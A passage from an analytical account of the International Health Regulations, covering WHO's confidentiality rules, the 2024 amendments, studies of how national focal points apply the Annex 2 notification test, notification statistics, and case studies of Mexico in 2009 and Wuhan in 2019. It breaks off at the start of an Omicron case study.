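WHO must consult the state before sharing the information, but it does not need the state's consent once a condition applies. For example, if a sailor from the port town falls ill abroad and WHO confirms the link, it can brief every State Party on the dockworkers in confidence through the Event Information Site. According to the 2023 report, only WHO can post there, so focal points cannot use the site to notify an event or exchange information with one another.

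WHO may go further and tell the public only if other information about the same event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. An article in the local newspaper alone would therefore not let WHO publish the ministry's report while the ministry's information was still confidential.

These limits cover what states themselves report. A government cannot use them to suppress information that WHO obtained from a doctor or a journalist.

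In *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, Phelan and Gostin (2025) argue that early reports are most useful when WHO shares them openly with all member states. That is clearly true for neighbouring countries, which could start checking arrivals or warning their hospitals. But a government decides whether to report before it knows how other countries will use the information. Confidentiality makes reporting less risky than it was under the old regulations, when WHO published notified cases automatically.

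### Risks that appear in another country

Under Article 9, a state must also tell WHO about some health risks outside its territory, as far as practicable within 24 hours of receiving evidence of them. This duty covers risks that may spread disease internationally and are evident from imported or exported human cases, contaminated goods, or carriers such as infected mosquitoes.

This duty avoids two weaknesses of ordinary notification. The 24-hour deadline starts when the state receives the evidence, so officials cannot postpone it by leaving an Annex 2 assessment open. The reporting state also usually risks less by reporting. When Britain told WHO about the Qatari patient with MERS in 2012, it had little reason to fear a ban on British goods.

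The duty still depends on somebody linking an illness to travel. A doctor who does not ask a feverish sailor where he has been will treat him as a local patient, and the neighbouring country will have no evidence to send.

### What changed in 2024

The proposals states submitted in 2022 would have tightened almost every step of this process. WHO's *Reference document* (2023) prints them beside the Review Committee's advice. The table compares the changes states adopted with some of the stricter proposals that failed.

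| Article | Adopted in 2024 | Proposed but not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, surveillance | States must also build the capacity to prevent events | WHO to develop early warning criteria and keep updating its risk assessment of an event |
| 6, notification | WHO must pass relevant notifications to other competent organisations as well as the IAEA | States to assess events within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the information, and to share genetic sequences |
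| 7, unusual events | No change | States to hand over samples and genetic material within a fixed number of hours |
| 8, consultation | States "should" consult WHO "in a timely manner"; previously they "may" | Compulsory consultation within 72 hours if officials cannot complete the test |
| 9, other reports | No change | WHO to be free to act on unofficial reports without first consulting the state |
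| 10, verification | WHO must offer help upon receiving information about a possible emergency, and "should" share what it knows if the state declines and the risk justifies it | WHO to make the offer within 24 hours, to treat 48 hours of silence as a refusal, and then to share the information |
| 11, sharing by WHO | The first condition for sharing now mentions a pandemic emergency | WHO to share information whenever it decides that other states need it to assess their risk |

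The committee liked the 48-hour proposal, which it thought would make an existing obligation clearer. Putting the limit in Article 6 would also have required states to assess each event within two days, so the ministry in the port town could not have kept its file open until 30 March. But under the draft, the 48 hours began only when the focal point received the information, so another department could have kept them from starting by withholding the hospital's report. The committee pointed out that a state's duty to assess an event does not depend on whether the focal point has heard of it.

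The committee opposed compulsory consultation because it feared that a rule limited to cases of insufficient information would turn an informal conversation into a legal procedure, and that states would stop voluntarily mentioning other events. This is plausible, but the committee also remarked that states seldom use Article 8, which suggests there was little to lose. A better objection is that a government that did not want to talk to WHO could easily have avoided the rule by claiming to have enough information and answering no to three questions.

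States adopted the committee's alternative, "should". Phelan and Gostin regard the word as a deliberate choice that expresses an expectation without imposing a strict duty. Gostin sat on the committee, so he is not a neutral judge of its advice, but he and Phelan also describe most of the wording changes in this part of the regulations as "hortatory rather than binding".

The committee thought that the proposed verification deadlines were unrealistic for governments that need approval at several levels, and that treating silence as refusal would make the article punitive. The regulations already require a state to reply and provide the available information within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify a report. WHO asked China about the pneumonia cluster in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. This late reply is only one case, but it suggests that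 a shorter or additional deadline would not have helped much by itself.

The committee's chair and vice-chair put more weight on incentives. In their preface, they acknowledged that states have often notified WHO late, including during COVID-19. They wanted the regulations to encourage openness instead of punishing it, which a deadline alone cannot do.

### Why genetic sequences were left out

A virus's genetic sequence, the order of the chemical units in its genes, lets laboratories elsewhere design tests and begin work on vaccines before they have a sample. Several proposals would have required states to send sequences to WHO after a notification. One of these made the requirement depend on a country's capacity and national law. A different proposal would have given states no duty to share sequences until they had agreed on a working system for sharing the benefits fairly. It reflected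 the concern that a country could supply the data for a vaccine and then be unable to obtain the vaccine.

The committee generally supported a duty to share "genetic sequence data if available", along with a multilateral arrangement on benefits. It noted that sequences already circulate through public databases that WHO can use but does not govern. It was less supportive of a deadline for physical samples, for which the proposal had left the number of hours blank. Laboratories cannot always ship samples quickly because of legal requirements and logistics.

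None of this entered the regulations. The duty to hand over samples had also dropped out of the negotiations in 2005. States took the question to the talks on a separate pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, leaving the details of the sharing system to an annex.

Article 6 requires a state to send laboratory results where possible, and a sequence is arguably a laboratory result. But states considered an explicit duty to share sequences and dropped it, so WHO would find it hard to press that reading on a government that had notified a new virus and wanted to withhold the sequence.

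## Do officials reach the same answer?

The four questions require judgement, so two offices with the same facts can reach different answers. Researchers have tried several times to find out how often this happens.

Testing began while the annex was still a draft. *Proposed new International Health Regulations 2005* (Morris, Ward and Nicoll, 2004) reported a British validation of the algorithm less than six months before the Assembly adopted the regulations. The expert group redrew the flowchart two months after the paper was published, so the trial tested an earlier version. A workshop in 2006 then assessed the algorithm on ten events. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein and colleagues) reports that the workshop found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, but adds that nobody had published the study or described its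 methods.

### Ten invented events

The pneumonia that resembled SARS and the untreatable *Klebsiella* come from a much larger test, which Haustein and colleagues ran between November 2009 and January 2010. They invited 193 focal points, and 142 (74%) completed the survey. Respondents read ten short descriptions of invented events. For each one, they answered the four Annex 2 questions, decided whether the regulations required notification, and gave their personal opinion. They could also answer "don't know".

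About half of the people who replied were doctors, and a third called themselves epidemiologists. In the previous year, 18% had not used Annex 2, and another 51% had used it less than once a month.

The researchers gave the same events to seven public health experts for comparison, and treated an answer as correct only if at least five of the seven agreed on it. Six of the experts had taken part in a WHO consultation on Annex 2 in 2008, and the seventh, Preben Aavitsland, had led the group that redrew the flowchart in 2005. The panel members therefore knew well what the drafters wanted the test to catch, but they were not outsiders.

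The experts would have notified WHO of five of the ten events, but not of four others. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The table shows the events that Haustein and colleagues discuss in detail.

| Event | Expert panel | Where focal points disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia resembling SARS, with deaths among health workers | Notify | Spread, restrictions |
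| Drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic | Notify | Spread |
| Failure of HIV drugs | Notify | Spread, restrictions |
| Wheat contaminated with ochratoxin A | Notify | Spread, restrictions |
| A case of wild polio | Notify | Questions not needed |
| Moderate rise in dengue | Do not notify | Seriousness, spread |
| Untreatable *Klebsiella* | Do not notify | Unusualness |
| Accident with blast and burn injuries | Do not notify | The final decision |
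| Foot-and-mouth disease | No agreed answer | Seriousness |

Focal points did well on the five notifiable events. Between 76% and 91% of them wanted to notify WHO of each one, and the median office identified four of the five (80% sensitivity). They did much worse on the four events that the panel judged not notifiable. Only 42% to 60% agreed with the panel on each of these, and the median office correctly left out two (50% specificity). The median office would have notified WHO of seven of the ten events.

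For every event in the survey, at most 91% of focal points gave the panel's answer. Even for polio, which is always notifiable, at least 9% did not say that the regulations required a report.

Individual offices scored an average of 6.2 out of 9 on the events where the panel had a clear view. That is better than chance, but an office that answered "notify" for every event would have scored 5. Offices that used Annex 2 more often scored higher, as did those in richer countries, but these two factors together explained only 15% of the variation in scores.

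Respondents disagreed most about the risk of international spread. For five of the nine events that needed the four questions, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on an answer to this one. Yet in four of those five cases, a large majority still decided to notify, which the two-of-four rule makes possible. Nearly everyone thought the SARS-like pneumonia was serious and unusual, so their disagreement about whether it would cross a border did not change the result. Disagreement mattered more when only one question had an obvious yes, as in the *Klebsiella* outbreak.

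### Officials who overruled the test

All seven experts followed the two-of-four rule in every assessment, but 64% of focal points broke it at least once, affecting 15% of all their assessments.

Respondents who broke the rule mostly did so by deciding against notification despite two or more yeses. Excluding polio, they found two or more yeses in 71% of assessments, judged that the regulations required notification in 66%, and personally favoured it in 62%. The gap between the first two figures is 5 percentage points, much smaller than 15, so some offices must also have wanted to notify events with fewer than two yeses.

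Officials were more accurate than they would have been if they had followed the rule. Haustein and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every event with two yeses had been notified to WHO. Median specificity would have fallen from two events out of four to one, and sensitivity would not have improved significantly. Respondents had apparently answered yes too freely, then used common sense to correct for this when deciding whether to notify. For one of the panel's sixteen "no" answers, only 14% of focal points agreed.

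The experts reached a similar result without breaking the rule because they answered the individual questions more strictly. An official who thinks a dengue outbreak is too ordinary to report can answer no on seriousness and stay within the regulations, but one who records two yeses and doesn't report it has documented a breach. Training officials to answer each question more strictly would therefore do more good than only telling them to follow the two-yes rule, which on these figures would have produced more needless reports.

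### How far the survey can be trusted

The respondents knew that no report would reach WHO and no trading partner would react. Haustein and colleagues warn that some may have chosen to notify because it seemed the more respectable answer, which would inflate sensitivity. They also note that real events change from day to day, whereas respondents received all the facts at once in a few fixed sentences. In a real outbreak, the decision may belong to a minister or to experts outside the focal point. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not tell whether one person or a whole team answered.

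They also accept that their panel's answers are not correct for every setting, and that ten events may not represent the risks countries meet. These limits matter most for specificity, which is based on only four events, so an office's score could only move in steps of 25 percentage points. At least two of the four, the dengue and the *Klebsiella*, were close calls. The 50% therefore does not measure how officials treat typical harmless events.

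Edelstein and colleagues avoided the problem of having few events by using real ones. They worked backwards from the most recent entry in a published list of emerging infectious diseases recorded between 1940 and 2004, and ended with 175 events that had enough information. One investigator applied the four questions strictly to each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight whether the event had been serious and unusual, had spread abroad, and had led to restrictions. If the experts agreed with at least two of these statements, the event counted as one of international concern.

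By that standard, 46 of the 175 events were of international concern. The investigator would have notified WHO of 44 of them, a sensitivity of about 96%. The investigator would also have notified WHO of 80 of the other 129, which gives a specificity of 38%. Just over a third of the notifications would have been for events the experts later considered important.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' on restrictions for 96% of events and on spread for 81%, but on unusualness for only 58% and on seriousness for 50%. In the earlier survey, people agreed easily about seriousness in the clear cases and disagreed about spread, but the two studies measured different things. Haustein and colleagues measured whether officials agreed with one another and with a panel reading the same description, while Edelstein and colleagues compared one person's forecast with what happened. Officials can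 agree that a cluster of unexplained deaths looks serious even if it ends the following week.

Hindsight is a harsh standard for an early warning rule, because this study counts a correct notification as a false alarm if the outbreak later dies out. The 38% therefore reflects the false alarms that come with early reporting more than it reflects mistakes. The cases in the sample were also all emerging infections, nearly a third of them drug resistance, and a new disease tends to qualify as unusual just because it is new. Edelstein and colleagues were unsure whether their results would hold for chemical or radiation accidents or for well-known diseases.

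### What these rates would mean for WHO

Suppose officials assess 100 events, ten of which are notifiable. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 50%, they would report eight of the ten, miss two, and unnecessarily notify WHO of 45 of the other 90. The table compares these results with those for strict use of the rule and for the study of past outbreaks.

| Source of the rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct notifications | Unnecessary notifications |
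|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haustein and colleagues, focal points' own decisions | 80% | 50% | 8 | 45 |
| Haustein and colleagues, two-of-four rule applied strictly | about 80% | 25% | 8 | about 68 |
| Edelstein and colleagues | 96% | 38% | about 10 | about 56 |

In the first and third rows, about 15% of the notifications would be correct. In the second, the share would be about 11%.

These figures are only illustrative because the first two rows come from nine invented events. They probably overstate the number of needless reports, since a working office discards the least worrying events before anyone applies Annex 2, as Edelstein and colleagues note. Haustein and colleagues also chose events that varied in how likely officials were to report them, so the set contained more difficult cases than a normal month would.

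Both teams thought the low specificity was tolerable as long as WHO received few notifications. If the number rose, Edelstein and colleagues would want better training as well as tighter criteria.

### Later exercises

No later team seems to have repeated Haustein's design with new events. WHO has since run many exercises for focal points, but mainly to give them practice.

In the WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Exercise JADE 2018* (2019), 27 focal points spent five hours responding by email to an invented outbreak of listeria, a foodborne bacterium. By the time the organisers asked them to apply Annex 2, there were 100 confirmed cases and 18 deaths, and investigators had traced the bacteria to tomatoes that a farm might have exported. Of the 21 focal points that answered, 20 decided to notify. WHO answered yes to all four Annex 2 questions.

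The agreement was strong, but the case was easy. In the scenario, the health ministry had confirmed 88 cases and 16 deaths nineteen days earlier, in a country that normally saw only scattered cases. That was already enough to answer yes to two of the test's questions. The exercise did not show whether the offices would have acted then. It also included no event that they should not have reported, so it did not measure specificity.

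The organisers learned more about practical problems. Many of the registered email addresses and telephone numbers no longer worked, and several offices could not log in to the Event Information Site. A focal point with these problems could answer all four questions correctly and still take hours to reach anyone.

Other exercises have gone beyond familiar infections. WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Exercise JADE 2023* (2024) describes a radiation accident scenario, and WHO's 2025 exercise in South-East Asia used a food safety event. The longest series takes place in the Western Pacific, and Goddard, Khut and Samaan's *Exercise Crystal* (2025) analyses it from 2008 to 2024. Each exercise gives many officials the same scenario, which is useful for practising procedures. Measuring sensitivity and specificity would require a mix of events, including some deliberately unimportant ones.

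### What focal points said about the test

While Haustein and colleagues were testing how officials used Annex 2, a second team asked officials what they thought of it. For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 focal points by telephone, choosing more from poorer countries so that their views would count. They then surveyed all 193 focal points online and received 133 replies.

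Of the focal points who replied, 88% rated their knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent, 77% said they always or usually used it to assess possible emergencies, and 95% found it always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify. But these are the officials most likely to support the regulations, and they knew that WHO had commissioned the study. Their confidence is also hard to reconcile with the other survey from the same winter, in which most offices broke the test's central rule. The annex is easy to misremember. Even Anema and colleagues list cholera and dengue in their introduction among the diseases that a state must notify, although it only has to assess them.

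Focal points were less positive about using the annex for events other than infections. While 88% considered it fully relevant to smallpox, only 44% said the same of chemical contamination and 27% of diseases among animals. Some interviewees found it hard to judge the severity of a chemical spill or food contamination without an accepted ranking of toxins and germs. They also had much less to base their assessments on, as the next table shows.

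| Type of event | Focal points with access to data |
|---|---|
| New type of human influenza | 95% |
| Contaminated food | 70% |
| Infectious disease among animals | 61% |
| Contaminated water | 57% |
| Faulty or contaminated medicines | 48% |
| Chemical contamination of products or the environment | 39% |
| Bioterrorist attack | 34% |
| Radionuclear spill | 29% |

In both the survey of invented events and the study of past outbreaks, assessors already had the information, so neither could detect failures caused by missing data.

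Anema and colleagues also asked focal points what worried them about contacting WHO early. The most common concerns were unnecessary media attention (28%), alarm in their own government (25%) and alarm in WHO (23%), while 18% worried about travel or trade restrictions. When asked about talking to neighbouring countries, 31% feared alarming the neighbour's government and 22% feared restrictions. More than two in five had none of the listed concerns in either case. Only a minority of the people who send the reports therefore feared restrictions, though this fear may be more common among the politicians above them.

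Those superiors often influence whether focal points notify WHO. Although 89% of focal points thought the 24-hour deadline was reasonable, 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Interviewees called the resulting delays inevitable.

### Does vague wording lead to more reports or fewer?

WHO recorded few notifications from focal points in the first years under the new regulations, although the broad criteria had seemed likely to produce too many.

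Anema and colleagues suggest that the broad wording may have reduced reporting instead. A criterion without a threshold leaves the decision to the official, who may wait out of caution. If a focal point wants to notify WHO and a superior does not, the superior can always argue that the event is not "serious". The researchers therefore wanted WHO to publish more worked examples, so that the focal point could cite a similar case that required notification.

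Haustein and colleagues blame countries' failure to notify WHO of real events on domestic obstacles: weak surveillance, poor communication between offices, and political or economic concerns. They argue that the test itself was probably not the cause, because officials flagged most of the notifiable events when they had the facts.

The survey is evidence against the idea that vague criteria alone keep officials silent, since respondents used the same criteria and reported too much. But the survey also removed pressures that might lead an official to use the vagueness to avoid reporting, such as the risk to tourism from a real dengue outbreak. It seems likely that vague wording strengthens whichever way an office already leans, towards notification in an anonymous survey and towards delay when a minister is anxious. The two explanations would then work together, because officials whom the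 barriers gave a reason to delay could use the vague wording to justify it.

The barriers still seem to matter more, because they can stop an event before anyone applies the criteria. In 2009, Armstrong, McNabb and colleagues surveyed state-level epidemiologists in the United States about how they decided whether to tell the federal government of an unusual event (*Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, 2010). Of the 47 jurisdictions that replied, 25% used WHO's algorithm and 28% used their own state's. The rest used something else or were not sure. Even in a country with far better surveillance than most, a state could therefore decide not to report an outbreak based on criteria unrelated to Annex 2.

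*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (2021) found that about three-quarters of the focal points that had notified WHO of an event said they based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5% said they had ever decided not to notify a potential emergency. One of these explained that staff had applied the test late, another that the infected people had already left the country, and a third that it was someone else's job. One wrote "maybe fear of its impact". Most of these are the kind of barrier Haustein and colleagues had in mind.

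One other reason given for not notifying, that "it was a local outbreak with no risk of international spread", supports Anema and colleagues. Under the two-of-four rule, an event with no such risk must still be notified if it meets two of the other three criteria. The office may have had another good reason not to notify, but it may also have treated the test as a general question about international danger and answered it by instinct. The 5% is probably too low in any case, because an office that never assessed an event would not remember deciding against notifying it.

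The two teams disagree less than it appears. WHO paid for both studies, and two of its officials, Hollmeyer and Hardiman, co-wrote both papers. WHO's summary of the research gives only the explanation in which the annex is not at fault and omits the suggestion about vague wording. Both teams still asked WHO for more example cases and more specific guidance, and half of the focal points in Anema's survey wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Examples would help the focal point who has to persuade two other offices before sending a report, but would do little for the one who learns about a chemical spill from the newspaper.

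## What states have notified in practice

States send WHO few formal notifications. WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific received 89 between September 2006, shortly before the current regulations took effect, and January 2017. The region has 27 States Parties, including China, Japan, Viet Nam and Australia, so the average state sent about one every three years.

Of the 89 notifications, 43 concerned influenza viruses new to humans. In 32 of these, a country reported the arrival of the H1N1 strain that caused the 2009 pandemic. Another 11 notifications concerned Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can harm unborn children. The nuclear accident in Japan was the only event not caused by an infection or other disease. Every State Party in the region except Tuvalu sent at least one notification.

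The total depends heavily on what counts as one event. WHO staff compiled it from about 34,000 archived emails, treating a country's first human case of a new influenza virus as an event and its later cases as updates. By that rule, the region sent four notifications of H5N1 bird flu. Another tally for the same region lists 24, from four countries and areas, apparently because it counts later cases separately.

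The emails also show that five countries consulted WHO about 14 events that they did not have to notify or could not yet classify. Focal points contacted one another about 273 events, often to trace travellers or pass on a patient's details. A low number of notifications therefore does not mean that focal points were idle or didn't know how to use the system.

### Who tells WHO first

WHO hears about many more events than states formally notify, and it records them in an internal database, the Event Management System. In a joint report on Africa, the Americas and Europe, WHO (2018) lists three reasons for opening an entry: a state has notified WHO, WHO has asked a state to verify an unofficial report, or a state needs WHO's help. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes a stricter rule in *Acute public health events assessed by the Alert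 and Response Operations teams* (2020), under which an event belongs in the database if it meets at least two of the Annex 2 criteria.

The database held 5,884 events for 2001 to 2017. By the end of 2020 the total had reached 7,321, according to PAHO (2022). The table shows how often national authorities were the first to tell WHO.

| Region and period | Events recorded | First reported by national authorities | Replies when WHO asked for verification |
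|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, 2017 | 142 | 13 (9%) | Not systematically recorded |
| Americas, 2017 | 119 | 63 (53%) | 14 of 37 within 24 hours |
| Europe, 2017 | 49 | 28 (57%) | 15 of 20 within 24 hours |
| Americas, July 2023 to March 2024 | 118 | 94 (80%) | 19 of 22, at any time |

In 2017 national authorities were the first source for about a third of the events in the three regions. The African figure probably understates how much governments there reported. WHO coordinates much of the routine surveillance in that region, so its staff may find an outbreak in data that a health ministry collected, and the database then lists WHO as the first source.

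A state can also obey the rules without being WHO's first source of news about an event. If a newspaper reports an outbreak on Monday and the government notifies WHO on Tuesday, the government may have met every deadline. In the Americas and Europe, the share of events that WHO first heard about from states rose between 2007 and 2014 and then fell. WHO suggested that its own monitoring of the media and other sources might have become faster. If so, the share could have fallen without any government becoming more secretive.

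The most recent breakdown of events by source covers only the Americas. PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024) reports that national authorities were the first source for 80% of events, and that focal points supplied most of these reports. PAHO's staff also screened about 1.64 million articles and found 1,590 possible signals, of which only 22 needed verification by a government. Governments answered 19 of the 22 requests, and Venezuela did not answer the other three.

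The rise from 53% to 80% may be a real improvement, although the region's share has gone up and down before. Reporting was very uneven. Mexico had 19 events, more than any other country in the region, while ten of the 35 states had none. Most of the ten are small, and nothing notable may have happened there in eight and a half months, but a zero could also mean that a country failed to detect an event.

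There is no comparable global figure. WHO's annual report for 2023, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), notes continuing delays in notification and verification but does not give the share of events by source. In May 2026 Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked WHO for more information about verification requests that states had not answered within 24 hours, and why they had not. PAHO (2020) put the share of replies within 24 hours in 2019 at 43% in the Americas and 88% in Europe.

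Governments usually answer eventually. Of the events recorded in the Americas up to 2017, only 2% remained unverifiable because the authorities supplied no information, compared with about 6% in Africa and Europe. On these figures, slow answers are a much more common problem than refusals.

### Mostly infections, and no flood

The joint report also classifies the events from 2001 to 2017 that WHO substantiated, meaning that WHO confirmed a hazard or found more cases than normal.

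| Hazard | Africa (1,363 events) | Americas (935 events) | Europe (534 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| Food safety | 2% | 9% | 15% |
| Disease from animals | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Radiation | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Other or undetermined | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Infections made up 83% of the total. The database has only 40 chemical events over 17 years, from three regions with a total of 135 member states. Few focal points have access to data on chemical contamination, so many other chemical events probably never reached the database.

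The food safety figures also suggest that notifications depend partly on a country's ability to detect events. They include 80 events in Europe and 22 in Africa, although unsafe food is unlikely to be a smaller problem in Africa. A country with food inspectors and good laboratories can trace a dozen illnesses to one batch of salad, while the same illnesses elsewhere may look like ordinary diarrhoea. Food safety also makes up a larger share of Europe's events, but part of that difference arises because Africa has more large outbreaks of infectious disease, which lower the share of everything else.

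Researchers found that Annex 2 has low specificity, but it has not overwhelmed WHO with needless reports. WHO recorded 411 events worldwide in 2017, just over one a day. In the Americas, about 43% of the events recorded since 2001 turned out to be within normal limits or to pose no international risk. The recorded events include rumours that WHO picked up itself, so this percentage does not measure how often states notify unnecessarily, but a system with this many false alarms is still manageable.

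### What slows focal points down

In the 2019 survey, only 5% of focal points recalled deciding against a notification. The researchers, who worked with WHO officials, also asked what affects focal points' ability to notify WHO on time. They based the 56-question online survey on 25 interviews, and in October and November 2019 they invited all 196 States Parties to reply in any of six languages. They received 121 answers (62%), 16 of them incomplete. About 13% of respondents said they had never notified WHO of a potential emergency.

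The survey listed eleven factors that might affect timely notification. The table shows the ten for which the researchers gave percentages.

| Factor | Share of focal points citing it |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| Lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
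| Damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance or detection | 31% |

The uncertainty over how to report is surprising, since 96% of respondents said they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with WHO. Some of the uncertainty may be about domestic procedures. Only 55% thought that most or all of the relevant officials in other ministries knew how and when to contact the focal point. More than a third needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before notifying WHO, and about 17% lacked adequate information technology.

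Most focal points (69%) said they usually notified WHO between 24 and 48 hours after deciding that an event was notifiable, and another 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. The regulations allow 24 hours, so by their own account more than a quarter of these offices routinely missed the deadline, and many of the others probably did too.

The survey is biased because 38% of states did not answer, and offices with few staff or an uncomfortable record had less reason to. It is also a poor guide to missed outbreaks. Weak surveillance came near the bottom of the table, but events that a focal point never heard about would not be counted as late reports.

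### Three reasons for silence

A state that does not notify WHO of an outbreak may not have detected it, perhaps because doctors treated the cases separately or no laboratory could identify the cause. Officials may also have assessed the event and judged it to be below the threshold, or recognised that it was notifiable and withheld it. These cases look the same to WHO because it receives no notification in any of them, but they need different remedies. Better laboratories help with undetected outbreaks and worked examples help with misjudged ones, but neither does much when a government has decided not to report.

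Poor detection is common. Suthar, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learnt from implementation of the International Health Regulations*, report that only 42 of 192 countries had the required core capacities by the original deadline of June 2012. At the end of 2015, 127 countries still lacked them, so in much of the world an outbreak could grow for weeks before national authorities knew about it.

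Separating misjudgement from concealment is harder. The experts who reviewed the regulations after the 2009 pandemic saw signs that some countries set a high threshold for notification. This could happen because an official honestly reads "serious" too strictly or because a minister wants an excuse not to notify. Telling the two apart requires knowing what officials had been told by a particular day and what they did with that information. The table applies the four questions to three well-documented outbreaks on that basis.

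| Date and place | What officials knew | Serious | Unusual | Spread | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2009, Mexico | Hundreds of people in one village had a flu-like illness | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |
| 17 April 2009, Mexico | Respiratory outbreaks in several areas, and a severe, atypical pneumonia in another state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 27 December 2019, Wuhan | A hospital had a few patients, some from one family, with similar unexplained pneumonia | Arguable | Yes | No | No |
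| 31 December 2019, Wuhan | 27 cases, seven of them severe, many linked to one market | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable |
| 24 November 2021, South Africa | A heavily mutated virus, a rapid rise in infections, and a case in Hong Kong | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Influenza in Mexico, April 2009

In March and early April 2009, hundreds of people fell ill with fever and coughs in La Gloria, a village in the Mexican state of Veracruz. Mexico told WHO's office for the Americas about the outbreak on 12 April. American health officials later described this as a report under the regulations. By other accounts, WHO's staff had seen news stories about the village and asked Mexico on 11 April to verify them, which would make Mexico's message a prompt reply to that request.

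It was not yet clear that Mexico had to notify WHO. The number of patients was large for a village, but most were not dangerously ill, and influenza was still circulating elsewhere in the country. Five days later the case for notifying was much stronger. A patient in the southern state of Oaxaca had died of an atypical pneumonia, and on 17 April the government stepped up surveillance in hospitals throughout Mexico. Severe disease of unknown cause was enough to answer yes to two of the questions in Annex 2.

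The United States was the first to identify the virus, when its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found a new H1N1 influenza virus in two Californian children on 15 and 17 April. The children had never met, and neither had been near pigs, the usual source of such viruses. The American government notified WHO on 18 April. Both children recovered, so an official using only the four questions might have given a clear yes to just one, whether the event was unusual. But influenza from a new subtype is always notifiable, so officials did not have to decide whether two mild cases were serious.

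On 23 April a Canadian laboratory found the same virus in samples from Mexico, and Mexico told WHO that day. Until then, nobody could have known that the deaths in Mexico and the children's illnesses in California had a common cause. The evidence therefore suggests that the delay was mainly a failure of detection, in a country that had to send samples abroad for the decisive test. Mexico could still have notified WHO of an unexplained pneumonia on 17 or 18 April without knowing which virus was responsible. It is less clear how much it told WHO informally in those days, but there is little sign that it tried to hide the outbreak.

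The Director-General declared an international emergency on 25 April and advised countries not to close their borders. Argentina and Cuba suspended flights from Mexico anyway, China quarantined healthy Mexican travellers, and several countries banned pork from Mexico and the United States, though people do not catch influenza by eating pork. Economists later estimated that Mexico lost about US$2.8 billion in tourism income. Mexico's decision to report the outbreak can explain only part of this loss, since many tourists would have stayed away however the world had learned of the epidemic, and Mexico itself closed schools and restaurants.

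### Pneumonia in Wuhan, December 2019

The first known patients in Wuhan fell ill in the first half of December 2019. For about two weeks, hospitals treated them without connecting the cases, so this part of the delay was a failure of detection. On 27 December Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a provincial hospital, reported that several patients, including a couple and their son, had similar lung scans. An official could already have judged the event unusual, but with so few patients it was debatable whether it was serious.

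By 30 December a commercial laboratory had reported a SARS-like coronavirus in a patient's sample, and several hospitals had similar cases. That day the city's health commission sent hospitals internal notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. It told them to count and report their cases, and forbade anyone to release information without permission. Photographs of the notices were online within hours.

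The outbreak clearly met the test by 31 December, when the commission published its count of 27 cases. Accounts conflict about how WHO found out. WHO used the phrase "was informed" in its first public bulletin, and said in an early version of its timeline that the Wuhan commission had reported the cases. WHO later clarified that its office in China had found the commission's statement on a public website, and that its staff in Geneva had picked up a report from ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak news. China's government maintains that it informed WHO promptly and has kept it informed regularly since 3 January.

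It is debatable whether China missed the deadline for notification. A team from the national health commission reached Wuhan on 31 December, so Beijing knew of the cluster by then. Allowing two days to assess it and one to notify WHO, the deadline would have been 3 January, the day Chinese officials gave WHO information about the cases. That was too late as an answer to WHO's request of 1 January, but as a notification it may have been on time or only slightly late. However, WHO might not have heard anything by that date without the leaked notices and the public statement.

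The evidence of withholding is much stronger for what happened next. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat group. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by the first days of January, but the national commission told laboratories not to publish results without approval. The sequence became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without approval. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, although relatives of patients and some health workers had fallen ill well before that.

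Some of this delay may have been less deliberate. For part of January, the authorities counted mainly patients who had a link to the market. Counting this way leaves out people infected by relatives or in hospital, which makes it look as if the disease is not spreading. Officials in Beijing may have believed the figures, but that cannot explain the ban on releasing information or the reprimands. Probably nobody detected the outbreak for two weeks, local officials tried to keep it quiet for a few days, and the state then told WHO about it but held back some of the most useful facts.

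China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January, and a week later the Director-General declared an international emergency but advised against limits on travel and trade. The United States, Australia and many other countries soon barred most foreign travellers coming from China. By then they were reacting to thousands of cases, so these measures are weak evidence of how much an early and complete notification would have harmed China.

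### Omicron in southern Africa, November 2021

In November 2021 a private laboratory in South Africa noticed that one part of the standard COVID-19 test was failing in a growing number of positive samples, which can happen when the virus has changed. Scientists sequenced samples and by 23 November had found a variant with more than 30 mutations in the spike protein, the part of the virus that most vaccines target. Researchers in Botswana had found the same variant in foreign visitors, and Hong Kong had found it in a traveller from South Africa. Infections were rising quickly in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg.

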